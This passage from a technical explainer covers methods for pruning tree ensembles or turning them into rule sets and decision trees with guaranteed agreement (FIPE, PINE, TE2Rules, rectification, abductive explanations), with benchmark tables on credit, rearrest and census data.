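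The older methods try to pick a good subset of a given size, but they don't require it to agree with the original. The comparison shows that pruning for accuracy can change about one prediction in seven, even at a size where exact agreement is possible.

Running time varies far more than size. The next table shows results for two datasets, FICO on credit risk and ELEC2 on electricity prices, as the original ensemble grows. All runs used the faster version on a single processor core.

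| Original trees | FICO: trees kept | FICO: seconds | ELEC2: trees kept | ELEC2: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.2 | 30 | 12.4 | 7 |
| 100 | 18.0 | 107 | 20.2 | 120 |
| 200 | 18.0 | 208 | 39.6 | 1,272 |
| 500 | 18.0 | 593 | 79.0 | 8,762 |
| 1,000 | 18.0 | 1,434 | 104.4 | 26,493 |

For FICO, 1,000 trees shrink to 18 in 24 minutes. Shrinking ELEC2's ensemble to 104 trees takes more than seven hours. From the top row of the table to the bottom, ELEC2's ensemble grew 20-fold and the time grew almost 3,800-fold. Even ELEC2 loses nine-tenths of its trees, so exact equivalence still allows much smaller ensembles here, but finding them can take a long time.

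FICO's figure of 18 has a simple explanation, although Emine and colleagues don't give it. All 17 of its features are yes-or-no questions, so a one-question tree can only vote the way the feature answers, vote the opposite way, or give the same vote for every input. One tree with the net weight can replace all the trees that use the same feature, and another can replace all those whose vote never changes. Such an ensemble therefore never needs more than 17 + 1 = 18 trees. The rearrest data has 12 yes-or-no features, and there FIPE reduced 1,000 trees to an average of exactly 13. ELEC2's seven features are numerical, and trees can split each one at many different thresholds, so additional trees can keep adding new splits.

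Exact equivalence sometimes takes a long search and still leaves a large model. Deeper trees leave less to remove. *Free Lunch in the Forest* reports that, for ensembles of 200 trees, FIPE kept 19% to 21% of one-question trees but 59% to 68% of trees with depth 3, depending on how they were trained. For 50 gradient-boosted trees of depth 3 on house data, the faster version ran well over two hours and removed practically none. The search for the true minimum took even longer and removed one tree.

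Emine and colleagues suggest two ways to relax the search. One is to use an approximate oracle, which would be faster and might get very close to the original but could not certify the result. The other is to look for counterexamples only among plausible inputs, as PINE does.

### Running the result

A compressed model's speed depends on how many comparisons it makes per input, not on its total number of rules or leaves. The forests that Vidal and colleagues compressed have ten trees of depth 3, so each prediction takes up to 30 comparisons. The shallowest single trees that exactly reproduce these forests average 567 leaves but have an average depth of only 9.3, so they need less than a third of the comparisons, though they take up more memory. Minimising leaves instead of depth can make the tree slower. On the breast cancer dataset, it cuts the leaves from 2,279 to 890 but raises the depth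 from 12.5 to 18.

A program loses that speed if it stores the tree's leaves as a plain list of rules and tries them one after another. If an input's rule is halfway down the list of 2,279, the program must first reject more than 1,100 other rules, with at least one comparison each, while the original forest would have finished after 30 comparisons.

The rule list for the majority vote of 21 features is even slower to run. When the answer is no, the program has to reject all 352,716 "yes" rules, while the ensemble needs 21 tests. The decision diagram for the same vote also needs at most 21, because an input follows only one path through it. Long rule lists run fast only if the program arranges them so that rules share tests, which largely turns the list back into a tree or a diagram.

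Short lists don't have this problem. ECoTE's nine rules for film genres contain eight conditions in total, so a prediction takes at most eight tests, whereas the ensemble runs 20 trees. FIPE's smaller ensembles also save work. With one comparison per tree, 79 trees need 79 comparisons instead of 1,000, and the 18 trees for FICO need 18.

Whether the search saves time overall depends on how often the model runs. If the smaller FICO ensemble saved 10 microseconds per prediction, it would need about 143 million predictions to make up for FIPE's 1,434 seconds. A lender might never process that many applications, but a payment network could process that many transactions. If the application limits the delay for each prediction, the smaller ensemble helps from the first one.

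## Rules that never contradict the model but cover only the training data

Exact rule sets grow long largely because they must answer for every input in the feature space. If some inputs may go unanswered, a rule set can be much shorter and still match the model wherever it does give an answer. This requirement lies between logical equivalence and prediction equivalence, and it has two parts:

- Soundness: on every input in the feature space that satisfies a rule's conditions, the model gives that rule's prediction.
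- Coverage: every input in a chosen set C satisfies at least one rule.

An empty rule set is sound, and the single rule "always yes" covers every input, so neither soundness nor coverage is enough alone. Rules that are sound and cover every input in a set C match the model throughout C. If C is the whole feature space, the rules are logically equivalent to the model. If C is the training set, they are prediction equivalent to the model on that set, and they also match it on any other input they cover.

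In the three-tree vote, "if A then yes" is prediction equivalent but not sound, because the model answers no when only A is yes. The rules "yes if A and B" and "no if neither A nor B" are sound. They cover the four training inputs and give no answer on the other four. Covering all eight inputs takes six sound rules, three for each answer. Each answer needs its own rules, because an input that matches no "yes" rule may be one that the rules don't cover.

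Sound rules can't contradict each other, because if two of them gave different predictions for the same input, at least one would be wrong about the model. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* calls this a negative overlap. Negative overlaps are a common problem in rule sets learned directly from data, like the one about whether to go on a date.

### Abductive explanations

The usual way to find sound rules uses abductive explanations, which come from research on explaining single predictions. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of an input's feature values that guarantees the model's prediction whatever values the other features take. Minimal means that removing any value from the set would break the guarantee.

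One applicant to the two-tree lender has an income of 45, a debt of 15 and six years in the job. With that income, tree A gives at least −1, and with that time in the job, tree B gives +1.5. The sum is always above zero, so these two values guarantee approval whatever the debt. Neither is enough alone, so the two together are an abductive explanation. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* uses the term "weak" for a set of values that guarantees the prediction but may include some that aren't needed. A weak explanation also gives a sound rule, but any unneeded values may make the rule cover fewer inputs.

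A program can find a minimal explanation by starting with all the values and trying to remove them one at a time. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), the number of solver checks this takes is proportional to the number of values. Finding the explanation with the fewest values needs a more elaborate search. The survey contrasts both with anchors, a popular kind of explanation. Anchors are similar rules, but they are found by sampling inputs near the one being explained, so they only approximate the guarantee.

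*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that for boosted trees the guarantee applies to the predicted class, not the score, so inputs covered by the same explanation can have different scores.

### Building a rule set from explanations

Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *From Formal Boosted Tree Explanations to Interpretable Rule Sets*, turn such explanations into a rule set for boosted trees:

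1. Choose an input in C that no rule covers yet, and look up the trees' prediction for it.
2. List all the threshold conditions in the trees that this input satisfies.
3. Try removing each condition in turn. If a solver proves that the remaining conditions still guarantee the prediction, leave it out. Otherwise put it back.
4. Turn the remaining conditions into a rule, and repeat until the rules cover all of C.

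For step 3 they use the method from *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, by Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues. Like FIPE's oracle, the solver searches for the largest lead that a rival class can have over the predicted class, but only among inputs that satisfy the remaining conditions. If that lead is negative for every rival class, they can remove the condition. The solver can't be stopped early, because only a finished search proves that the lead is negative for all of these inputs.

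Yu and colleagues illustrate the method with six small trees for the iris data, two for each species. The trees test petal length at 2.60, 4.75 and 4.95 centimetres and petal width at 1.45, 1.65 and 1.75. A flower with petals 3.9 long and 1.1 wide, which the trees classify as versicolor, satisfies six conditions:

- length at least 2.60, below 4.75 and below 4.95
- width below 1.45, below 1.65 and below 1.75

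The conditions "length below 4.75", "width below 1.45" and "width below 1.65" can be removed. Every flower that meets the other three conditions still scores 0.608 for versicolor, compared with at most 0.447 for virginica and −0.415 for setosa. Those three conditions are all needed. Without "width below 1.75", for example, the rule would also cover flowers with wider petals, which the trees classify as virginica.

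The earlier method removes whole features instead of single thresholds and keeps the narrowest interval around each remaining value. For the same flower, it would give a rule for lengths from 2.60 to 4.75 and widths below 1.45, which covers far fewer flowers.

With the whole feature space as C, the algorithm produces four rules:

- length below 2.60: setosa
- length at least 2.60 and below 4.95, width below 1.75: versicolor
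- length at least 2.60 and width at least 1.75: virginica
- length at least 4.95: virginica

The thresholds make 16 cells, and these rules cover all of them, so the rules are logically equivalent to the six trees. The last two rules give the same prediction where they overlap.

Now suppose C contains only the five flowers that Yu and colleagues list as examples. Two of the three virginica flowers have petals shorter than 4.95, so only the third rule covers them. That rule also covers the other virginica, so if the algorithm reaches one of the two shorter-petaled virginica first, it can stop after three rules. No rule then covers flowers with long, narrow petals (at least 4.95 long and less than 1.75 wide), although the trees classify them as virginica. If the algorithm starts with the flower with the longest petals, it may find the fourth rule first and end up with all four.

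Yu and colleagues sort the conditions in step 3 by how often they hold among training examples of the predicted class. In their experiments, this order led to more general rules and smaller rule sets.

### Results on 59 datasets

Yu and colleagues split each of 59 public datasets into training and test data in five ways, or folds, which makes 295 runs. Each boosted tree model had 50 trees per class with a depth of up to 3, and each run was limited to one hour.

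Covering the whole feature space was practical on only six small datasets. The table compares the resulting exact rules with the smallest rule sets that fit the training labels perfectly, which another method learned without using the trees. Size is the total number of conditions, which seems to include one for each rule's prediction.

| Dataset | Accuracy of trees and exact rules | Size of exact rules | Accuracy of rules learned from labels | Size of rules learned from labels |
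|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiotocography | 100.0% | 3,120 | 100.0% | 21 |
| Hayes-Roth | 84.4% | 76 | 70.6% | 64 |
| Iris | 96.0% | 214 | 93.3% | 19 |
| New-thyroid | 96.7% | 3,614 | 91.6% | 23 |
| Orbit | 99.7% | 730 | 99.5% | 12 |
| Zoo | 96.0% | 1,422 | 93.1% | 30 |

The exact rules necessarily have the same test accuracy as the trees. On cardiotocography, 21 conditions are enough to classify every test example correctly, but describing the trees exactly takes 3,120. The number of conditions also depends heavily on the ensemble. The six-tree iris example needed only seven, while the full iris ensemble needs 214.

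Long rule sets can give short explanations of single predictions. On these six datasets, the explanation of a test prediction has between three and seven conditions on average, even where the whole rule set has thousands.

When the rules had to cover only the training set, the program returned a rule set within the hour in all 295 runs. That doesn't prove that the rules covered every training example, because the algorithm can stop at any point and return the sound rules it has found so far. The rule sets contained 621 conditions on average, and Yu and colleagues shortened them in two ways. Choosing the smallest selection of rules that still covered the training examples, without changing any rule, lowered the average to 584. Deleting conditions inside the rules lowered it to 213, and doing both lowered it to 158.

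### What the accuracy figures measure

The average test accuracy of these rule sets is between 54% and 57%, depending on the version, compared with 77% for the boosted trees. Yu and colleagues warn against comparing rule sets with boosted trees. If the rules keep all their conditions, they give the trees' answer on every input they cover, so the whole gap must come from inputs they don't cover. Since the gap is about 20 percentage points or more, at least about a fifth of the test inputs, on average, must have no matching rule.

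Yu and colleagues are not entirely clear about how they count an input that no rule covers. They define it as an error in one place but elsewhere mention a default rule that predicts the most common class in the training data. With the default rule, an uncovered input counts as correct if it belongs to that class. The default rule is not sound, so a rule set that includes it can contradict the trees on any input the other rules don't cover.

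Accuracy is also not fidelity, since the default rule can give the right label where the trees give a wrong one. *Forest-ORE* (2024) gives a more useful breakdown for its method of extracting rules from random forests. The rules cover 95.2% of the inputs and agree with the forest on 95.5% of those, but on only 54.5% of the rest. By construction, sound rules agree with the model on every input they cover, so the number to look for is their coverage on new data, which Yu and colleagues don't report.

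The averages for the exact rules and for the rules that cover only the training data can't be compared directly, because they cover different datasets. The exact rules average 95% accuracy on six small datasets, compared with 57% for training-set coverage. Those six datasets are easier, since the boosted trees themselves average 95% on them and 77% on all 59, so the gap is not evidence that full coverage raises accuracy by that much. The exact rules average about 1,500 conditions, only two and a half times the 621 for training-set coverage, but the larger figure leaves out the datasets on which full coverage was impractical.

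Comparisons with other rule learners also depend on how many runs finished, because a run that exceeds the time limit counts as 0% accuracy. The method that finds the smallest rule set that fits the training labels averages 18%, but it finished only 65 of the 295 runs, and its average accuracy on those works out to about 83%.

### Deleting more conditions

The second way of shortening the rules makes them unsound. The solver has already removed every condition it safely could from each completed rule, so deleting any of the remaining conditions would make the rule cover at least one input to which the trees assign a different class.

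The deletion step doesn't detect this because it checks only the training examples. In the three-tree vote, it could shorten "yes if A and B" to "yes if A", which is unsound. It also seems to compare the rules with the examples' labels rather than the trees' predictions. If so, the shortened rules may not even be prediction equivalent to the trees.

Yu and colleagues allow this because they want a rule set that is accurate and easy to read. The version with both reductions has the highest accuracy, 57.5%, probably because shorter rules cover more of the test inputs. But anyone who needs sound rules has to use one of the versions with 584 or 621 conditions, not the one with 158.

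### Precision on a sample: TE2Rules

*TE2Rules* (Lal, Chen and Mithal, 2022) also combines conditions from several trees, but it tests them on data instead of proving them. It is designed for models with two classes, where users mostly want to know why the model predicts one of them, such as "fraud". It takes the ensemble and a sample of data and looks for rules only for that class, called the positive class.

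In the first stage, each path from the root of a tree to any of its nodes is a candidate rule. Later stages combine paths from two trees, then three, and so on. The program accepts a candidate if its precision, the share of sample inputs satisfying it that the ensemble classifies as positive, is at least 95% by default. The search ends when the accepted rules cover all the sample inputs that the ensemble classifies as positive, or earlier if the user limits the number of stages. The program then selects a small set of rules that still covers the same inputs. Any input that satisfies none of the selected rules counts as negative.

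Lal and colleagues treat the result as equivalent to the ensemble and say that the method has a "100% fidelity guarantee given unlimited run-time". But the program measures precision and coverage on the sample, so the equivalence holds only on the sample, and only if the minimum precision is 100%. If the sample is the training data of the three-tree vote, TE2Rules would accept "if A then yes" in the first stage. Both sample inputs that satisfy the rule get a yes, and the sample has no other positive inputs to cover. The method would then report 100% fidelity even though the rule is unsound.

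The default setting doesn't guarantee full agreement even on the sample. For an ensemble of 20 trees on the rearrest data, that setting produced seven rules in 0.4 seconds, with 98.0% fidelity. Requiring 100% precision produced 19 rules in 49.5 seconds, with 100% fidelity. Larger ensembles can take much longer. With 50 trees on census data about income, combining paths from two trees took about two minutes and accounted for 94.4% of the positive predictions. Combining paths from three trees accounted for all of them but took almost seven hours.

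The difference between precision and soundness matters when someone reads the rules as facts about the model. One rule for the rearrest data predicts rearrest for anyone aged 19 or under, and Lal and colleagues say that it hints at possible discrimination. The rule is a good reason to examine the model more closely, but it shows only that the model predicts rearrest for nearly all such people in the sample. The model may make exceptions for others aged 19 or under, and a solver could check this by searching for an input in that age range for which the model does not predict rearrest.

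Liu and colleagues prove guarantees for their short rule lists, but these bound the error in predicting the true outcome rather than the lists' disagreement with the ensemble.

### Correcting a decision tree with sound rules

A decision tree gives an answer for every input, so it never has the gaps in coverage that a rule set can have. Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues (2025), in *A Rectification-Based Approach for Distilling Boosted Trees into Decision Trees*, start with an ordinary decision tree and correct it with sound rules from a boosted ensemble. When the tree and the ensemble disagree on an input, the program computes an abductive explanation of the ensemble's answer. It then changes the tree to give that answer on every input the explanation covers, a step they call rectification.

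In their example, a bank's ensemble approves a loan if the applicant earns more than 30,000 and has a permanent job. The decision tree also approves people with a permanent job who earn between 20,000 and 30,000. The disagreement appears with one such applicant, who has repaid an earlier loan. The explanation for the ensemble's refusal is that a salary of at most 30,000 is enough to refuse a loan, so the corrected tree refuses everyone at or below that level, including people who have never repaid a loan.

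The tree still wrongly approves anyone who earns more than 30,000 and has repaid a loan but has no permanent job. This error will remain until such a person applies.

Because the rules are sound, a correction can't introduce a new disagreement anywhere in the feature space, so agreement between the tree and the ensemble grows with every step. If corrections continued until no disagreement remained, the tree would be logically equivalent to the ensemble. If they stop earlier, the tree is certain to match the ensemble on every input that a correction covers. Elsewhere it gives its original answer, which may be wrong, and the finished tree doesn't show which inputs the corrections cover.

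Audemard and colleagues tested the method on 13 datasets. They trained the models on 70% of each dataset and used the other 30% to trigger corrections until the tree agreed with the ensemble on all those examples. The table gives medians over ten starting trees for four of the datasets. The last column covers a rival method that adds examples to the training data and retrains the tree after each disagreement.

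| Dataset | Disagreements at the start | Corrections needed | Nodes before | Nodes after | Agreement with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 153 | 153 | 512 | 12,273 | 94.2% |
| Biodegradation | 48 | 47 | 183 | 76,331 | 90.9% |
| Contraceptive | 126 | 113 | 676 | 4,543 | 94.6% |
| Rearrests | 254 | 71 | 1,022 | 465 | 99.6% |

Rectification reaches 100% in every row, but on the same inputs that triggered the corrections, so this figure doesn't measure how often the tree would match the ensemble on new inputs. The number of corrections is weak evidence of that. On the bank data, fixing 153 disagreements took 153 corrections, so a typical correction fixed only the input that triggered it and would probably help just as little on new inputs. On the rearrest data, each correction fixed between three and four disagreements on average, and the tree became smaller.

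The corrections may be narrow partly because the program uses weak abductive explanations, which are sound but can include unnecessary conditions. Each therefore covers fewer inputs than a minimal explanation would. Finding a minimal explanation is NP-hard for boosted trees, so the program uses a fast method instead.

Audemard and colleagues also tried a faster, heuristic version of the algorithm by Vidal and colleagues, which looks for a single tree that matches a random forest everywhere. With a four-hour limit and forests of ten trees, it finished on only two of the 13 datasets. The resulting trees had 281,752 nodes for the contraceptive data and 7.8 million for the rearrest data. The comparison is rough because the original models differ, but it suggests how much larger a tree would be if it had to match an ensemble on every input.

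The main benefit of the corrected tree is speed. For 100 inputs from the bank data, computing a minimal explanation directly from the boosted trees took 102 seconds on average, and 54 of the attempts timed out after three minutes. With the corrected tree, an explanation took 0.6 seconds. However, that explanation is guaranteed only for the tree. It holds for the boosted trees only if both models agree on every input it covers, and Audemard and colleagues point out that the two models are equivalent only on the data used for the corrections.

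### Explaining a different model

Another way to get faster explanations is to replace the tree ensemble with a model that is easier to analyse. *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles* (Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2026) trains a rule ensemble, in which each rule adds to the score of a class when its conditions hold. Its abductive explanations are valid for the rule ensemble over the whole feature space. But the rule ensemble learns directly from the data rather than from a tree ensemble's answers, so the two models are not guaranteed to agree on any input, including the training examples.

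Their fastest method also rounds the rules' scores, which makes the problem easier to solve. On images of handwritten digits, explaining one prediction of a tree ensemble took more than 3,000 seconds on average. It took about 1,060 seconds for rule ensembles with scores rounded to two decimal places, and 24 seconds with scores rounded to one.

The explanations are then valid for the rounded model. Rounding to one decimal place lowered test accuracy by 2.3 to 4.9 percentage points, so it must have changed at least that share of the test predictions. Rounding to two decimal places hardly changed accuracy, but some predictions may still have changed.

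All these guarantees also assume that the software is correct. Hu and colleagues left PyXAI, a program for explaining tree ensembles, out of their comparison because of documented defects. Audemard and colleagues used PyXAI to compute the explanations for their corrections. The defects don't affect their proofs and may not have affected their results. But a rule from a faulty program may be unsound, so important rules are worth checking with a second solver.

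## Requiring agreement only on plausible inputs

An input can be missing from a lender's records for three reasons. It may be impossible, like an applicant aged 20 with 25 years in the current job. It may be possible but rare, like an applicant with a very high income and no bank account. Or it may be ordinary, but nobody like that has applied yet.

Logical equivalence requires agreement on all of these inputs and can add rules for each, while prediction equivalence requires agreement on none of them, even the ordinary ones that matter most in daily use. Suppose the trees' thresholds make millions of cells, of which 5,000 are plausible and equally common. With 1,000 past applicants, about 82% of the plausible cells are empty, so about the same share of new applicants will fall in a cell where prediction-equivalent rules may give any answer.

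Most users would accept rules that disagree with the model on impossible inputs, as long as the two agree on ordinary ones. Users can either specify which inputs are impossible or estimate from data which ones are plausible.

### Writing down what can't happen

Equivalence given background facts, defined earlier, requires agreement only on inputs that satisfy certain constraints. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, apply the same idea to abductive explanations, and so to sound rules. They treat every input that breaks a constraint as a don't-care input. To explain a "yes", a program changes the model's answer to "yes" on all don't-care inputs and then looks for explanations in the usual way, and to explain a "no", it changes those answers to "no" instead. Counting don't-care inputs as "no" in both cases would make "yes"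 explanations longer, because they would need extra conditions to exclude every such input.

Their main example is a company's model for shortlisting students by the courses they took. One shortlisted student took probability and artificial intelligence (AI) but not logic or knowledge representation. Without constraints, the explanation is that the student took probability and AI but not logic. The school requires probability for anyone who takes AI, so the probability condition is redundant. For another student, the explanation shrinks from "logic and knowledge representation" to "knowledge representation".

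If a set of conditions guarantees the model's answer on all inputs, it also guarantees that answer on the inputs the constraints allow. An explanation found without constraints therefore stays valid when they are added, so it never needs more conditions and may need fewer.

A shorter explanation can cover fewer inputs. Gorji and Rubin trained a decision tree on 6,945 patients with head injuries. For one patient, the explanation without constraints has four conditions, two of which exclude the sixth and seventh of seven age groups. Every patient belongs to exactly one group, so "first age group" can replace both conditions. The new explanation has three conditions but covers one age group instead of five. Someone building a rule set would probably prefer the longer version, since covering the same five groups would take five of the shorter rules.

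Constraints can also increase the number of explanations. For one finished game of noughts and crosses, a decision tree's answer has 8 explanations without constraints. It has 11 if no square can hold both symbols, and 46 if the players must also take turns.

### What constraints cost

A program can quickly check a rule against a single decision tree, as explained in the section on computing time, but constraints on the inputs can make this check hard. Suppose a tree outputs the value of feature z, and the constraints allow z to be yes only if the other features solve a certain 3-SAT puzzle. The rule "always no" then matches the tree on every possible input only if the puzzle has no solution, so checking this rule is as hard as solving the puzzle.

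Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, study the case where a second model determines which inputs count as plausible. Their example is a decision tree that tells images of 0 from images of 1. A program can find a minimal explanation for such a tree in polynomial time. If the explanation has to hold only for real images of those digits, recognising them may take a neural network, and Amir and colleagues prove that the task then becomes NP-hard. *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* (2024) addresses the complexity for trees whose conditions depend on each other, as they usually do with numerical features.

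Another drawback is that constraints let in explanations that have little to do with the model. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, describe a model that repeats one feature. Suppose there are 21 features, the model repeats the last one, and a constraint makes the last feature yes exactly when at least ten of the other 20 are. For an input where all 21 are yes, "feature 21 is yes" explains the answer. So does any set of ten other features, which adds 184,756 explanations. All of them are correct on every input the constraint allows, even though the model uses only feature 21.

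Cooper and Amgoud remove these extras by rejecting an explanation if another one covers all the same possible inputs and more. In the example, this leaves only "feature 21 is yes". But checking whether an explanation passes this test is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, the same level as the shortest-rules problem for exact equivalence.

They also consider checking explanations only against a dataset. This is fast and works even if nobody can see inside the model. However, explanations of different predictions can then contradict each other. If a mouse is a mammal because it gives milk, and an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs, a platypus satisfies both explanations because it gives milk and lays eggs. True constraints don't cause this problem, for the same reason that sound rules never contradict each other.

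### Constraints learned from the data

According to *Theories*, a page in the documentation for the explanation software PyXAI, constraints can come from experts or from the nature of the data, as with the age thresholds mentioned earlier. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) extract further constraints automatically in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*. Their program ignores the labels, treats each feature in turn as the class to predict, and lists short rules that hold for all the training data. In a small extract from census records, it finds that every husband and every wife is married.

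The table gives averages for boosted trees on four datasets. The "why" columns give the number of features in the shortest abductive explanation. The "why not" columns give the smallest number of features that would have to change to get a different prediction.

| Dataset | Why, no constraints | Why, with constraints | Why not, no constraints | Why not, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (Adult) | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
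| Rearrests (COMPAS) | 3.91 | 3.09 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Lending | 1.99 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| Recidivism | 6.04 | 4.04 | 1.17 | 1.67 |

The "why not" figures rise because some entries can't be changed alone. Changing a separated man's status to "married" may change the prediction, but that change is impossible while the record still lists him as living outside a family, so both entries have to change together.

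The harder problems described above didn't slow the program down much in practice. Across 62 versions of 24 datasets, the average time per "why" explanation rose from 80 to 82 milliseconds for boosted trees and fell from 196 to 152 milliseconds for neural networks.

Yu and colleagues also used the constraints to recheck anchors, which are rules another method finds by sampling. For boosted trees, only 13.9% of anchors held over the whole feature space, but 73.0% held on the inputs the constraints allow. Most of the unsound anchors therefore failed only on inputs that, judging by the training data, can't occur.

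These figures depend on the constraints being true, and rules mined from data sometimes aren't. On average, a mined rule held for 99.1% of test examples. The program uses about 2,000 rules per dataset, so if each fails for 0.9% of new inputs, a new input breaks 18 of them on average. The failures may cluster in a few unusual inputs, but an explanation that relies on a rule has no guarantee for inputs that break it.

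One of their examples is the three-tree vote. Suppose the data suggest that A and B are both yes whenever C is no. The model answers yes when A and B are yes and C is no, and "C is no" becomes a complete explanation of that answer, although C voted against it. If the constraint is true, the rule "if C is no then yes" is odd but correct. If the constraint is false and all eight inputs can occur, the rule covers four of them and is wrong on three.

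To help people catch such errors, the program can list the mined rules behind an explanation. It tries removing each rule in turn and keeps only those the explanation needs. A person can then judge whether a rule such as "every husband is married" is a fact about people or a coincidence in the records.

Yu and colleagues also limit the mined rules to five conditions in most of their experiments. They do this to save time, but it also helps keep the requirement from becoming prediction equivalence again. Any input missing from the training data has some combination of values that no training example shares, so a long enough rule can forbid it. If the program used every rule that fits the data, however long, only the training inputs would remain possible, and agreement would be required only on them.

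### How PINE scores plausibility

Yajima and Matsui's PINE ("pruning with in-distribution equivalence") estimates which inputs are plausible without any constraints from the user. It removes trees using FIPE's counterexample loop, but searches for counterexamples only among plausible inputs. Like FIPE, it produces a smaller ensemble rather than rules.

To score an input, PINE first divides each numerical feature into four intervals. It then links the features in a Chow-Liu tree, a probability model in which each feature depends directly on at most one other, called its parent. (This tree makes no predictions and is separate from the trees in the ensemble.) PINE chooses the links that capture the strongest dependencies in the training data. The probability of an input is a product with one factor per feature:

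p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ given its parent) × … × p(xₚ given its parent)

The score is s(x) = −log p(x), so a higher score means a less plausible input. PINE adds a small number to every count, which gives even unseen combinations a probability above zero.

Suppose the three-tree vote has 1,000 training examples, 250 for each of the four combinations in which A equals B. If PINE adds one to each count, it estimates that B matches A with probability 501/502. A and C are each yes half the time, so an input where A and B match has probability 0.5 × 501/502 × 0.5, or about 0.25, and a score of 1.39. If A and B differ, the probability is about 0.0005 and the score is 7.6.

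### Setting the threshold

PINE next needs a threshold that separates plausible inputs from the rest. The user chooses a number α (alpha), the share of future inputs that may fall outside the plausible region. PINE then uses conformal calibration, a general method for setting thresholds on held-out data. It scores n inputs that played no part in training, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and takes the score in position k as the threshold τ:

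k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 calibration inputs and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th score. With α = 0.05 and fewer than 19 calibration inputs, k is larger than n, so PINE sets no threshold and the region is the whole feature space.

PINE searches for counterexamples as FIPE does, but also requires the score to be at most τ. Taking the logarithm turns the product of probabilities into a sum, which a mixed-integer program can handle. PINE also moves its interval boundaries to thresholds the ensemble already uses, because otherwise the solver might search a slightly different region and miss a counterexample.

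The region can be far smaller than the feature space. Every combination of intervals inside it has a probability of at least e^(−τ), and probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so it contains at most e^τ combinations. If A always equals B in the three-tree example, every calibration input scores 1.39. Since e^1.39 is about 4, the region contains only the four combinations in the training data, and PINE can keep either A or B and drop the other two trees.

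### Why the guarantee holds

With 99 calibration inputs and α = 0.1, the argument goes like this:

1. Assume that the calibration inputs and the new input come from the same source, so that their order carries no information. If we rank all 100 scores, the new one is equally likely to be in any position.
2. In positions 1 to 90, the new score is no higher than the 90th calibration score. The new input therefore falls in the plausible region with a probability of at least 90%.
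3. The solver has proved that the region contains no counterexample, so the two ensembles agree on every input in it.
4. They therefore agree on the new input with a probability of at least 90%.

The probability of agreement is at least 1 − α. It can be higher because the ensembles may also agree outside the region.

This probability is an average over all future inputs, so it may be much lower for a particular group. If 5% of applicants are self-employed, all of them could fall outside the region while the 95% guarantee still holds for applicants as a whole.

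### Results on 12 datasets

Yajima and Matsui tested PINE on boosted ensembles of 30 trees of depth 2. On average over 12 datasets, FIPE removed about 35% of the trees, while PINE removed 44.6% with α = 0.05 and 67.8% with α = 0.8. PINE's fidelity on test data fell only from 99.96% to 99.15%.

The table shows five of the datasets. The percentages under each method are the share of trees removed.

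| Dataset | FIPE | PINE, α = 0.05 | PINE, α = 0.8 | Fidelity at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima-Diabetes | 17.3% in 42.5 s | 22.7% in 48.1 s | 55.3% in 12.0 s | 98.3% |
| Rearrests (COMPAS) | 58.0% in 12.2 s | 77.3% in 1.7 s | 82.7% in 0.3 s | 100.0% |
| Spam | 2.7% in 875.5 s | 6.0% in 272.9 s | 48.7% in 6.2 s | 99.4% |
| Breast cancer | 26.0% in 45.2 s | 32.7% in 44.0 s | 88.0% in 0.5 s | 98.2% |
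| Balance-Scale | 71.3% in 43.2 s | 72.0% in 51.3 s | 74.7% in 11.7 s | 96.0% |

The plausibility condition makes each search more complicated, so PINE is sometimes slower than FIPE. On Pima-Diabetes with α = 0.05, it needed fewer rounds but slightly more time. On the census data with α = 0.1, it took 242 seconds against FIPE's 75 and removed only slightly more trees (22.0% against 21.3%).

With α = 0.8, the guarantee covers only 20% of future inputs. Measured agreement was much higher, at 99.15%, partly because PINE's loop starts from the training examples, which makes the result prediction equivalent for any α. In a separate test with α = 0.95, where the region contains only about 5% of inputs, PINE removed 70.8% of the trees and fidelity was still 98.77%.

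This is fairly good evidence that a prediction-equivalent model can match the original on most ordinary new inputs. The evidence may not apply to rules, which can differ from the ensemble in more ways than a reweighted selection of its own trees can. Selecting trees is also not enough by itself to produce such close agreement. When Yajima and Matsui set 18 pruning methods without guarantees to keep as many trees as PINE, the best method averaged 96.74% fidelity, compared with 99.57% for PINE.

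A user who cares about measured fidelity can choose α with another set of held-out data. For a target of 99%, picking the largest α that reached the target on this set removed 61.1% of the trees, but average fidelity on the test data was 98.76%. A more cautious rule that allows for sampling error gave 99.96% fidelity, but it removed only 39.2% of the trees and left the ensemble unpruned on four of the 12 datasets.

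### Which inputs PINE gives up

Yajima and Matsui looked at some of the counterexamples that PINE ignores. One from the rearrest data has both no prior offences and more than three. One from the census data combines preschool education with 13.5 years of schooling, and describes a wife who has never married. FIPE has to preserve the ensemble's predictions even on impossible inputs like these.

A user could also exclude such inputs from FIPE's search by adding constraints by hand, for example that "no prior offences" and "more than three" can't both be yes. That would keep the guarantee for every possible person, however unusual. PINE saves the user this work, but its score can't distinguish impossible inputs from rare ones, so it doesn't require agreement on either. Yajima and Matsui don't report how much of the extra pruning comes from each, which matters to an auditor, who may be interested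 mainly in how the model treats unusual people.

*PACE* (Akkerman, Guyard and colleagues, 2026) creates new trees before pruning. It can limit the required agreement to inputs that are plausible according to an isolation forest and for which the original ensemble prefers its chosen class by more than a set margin. An isolation forest is a set of random trees that separate unusual inputs from the rest after only a few splits.

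On the FICO credit data, starting from 100 trees of depth 2, a margin of 0.1 reduced the compressed model from 58 trees to 3. This suggests that most of the 58 trees were needed to reproduce close decisions. Dropping them may be acceptable if the goal is a faster model, but they might matter a great deal to an applicant who was narrowly refused. Akkerman and colleagues guarantee agreement throughout the chosen region, but without PINE's calibration there is no stated probability that a new input will fall inside it.

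### When the guarantee fails

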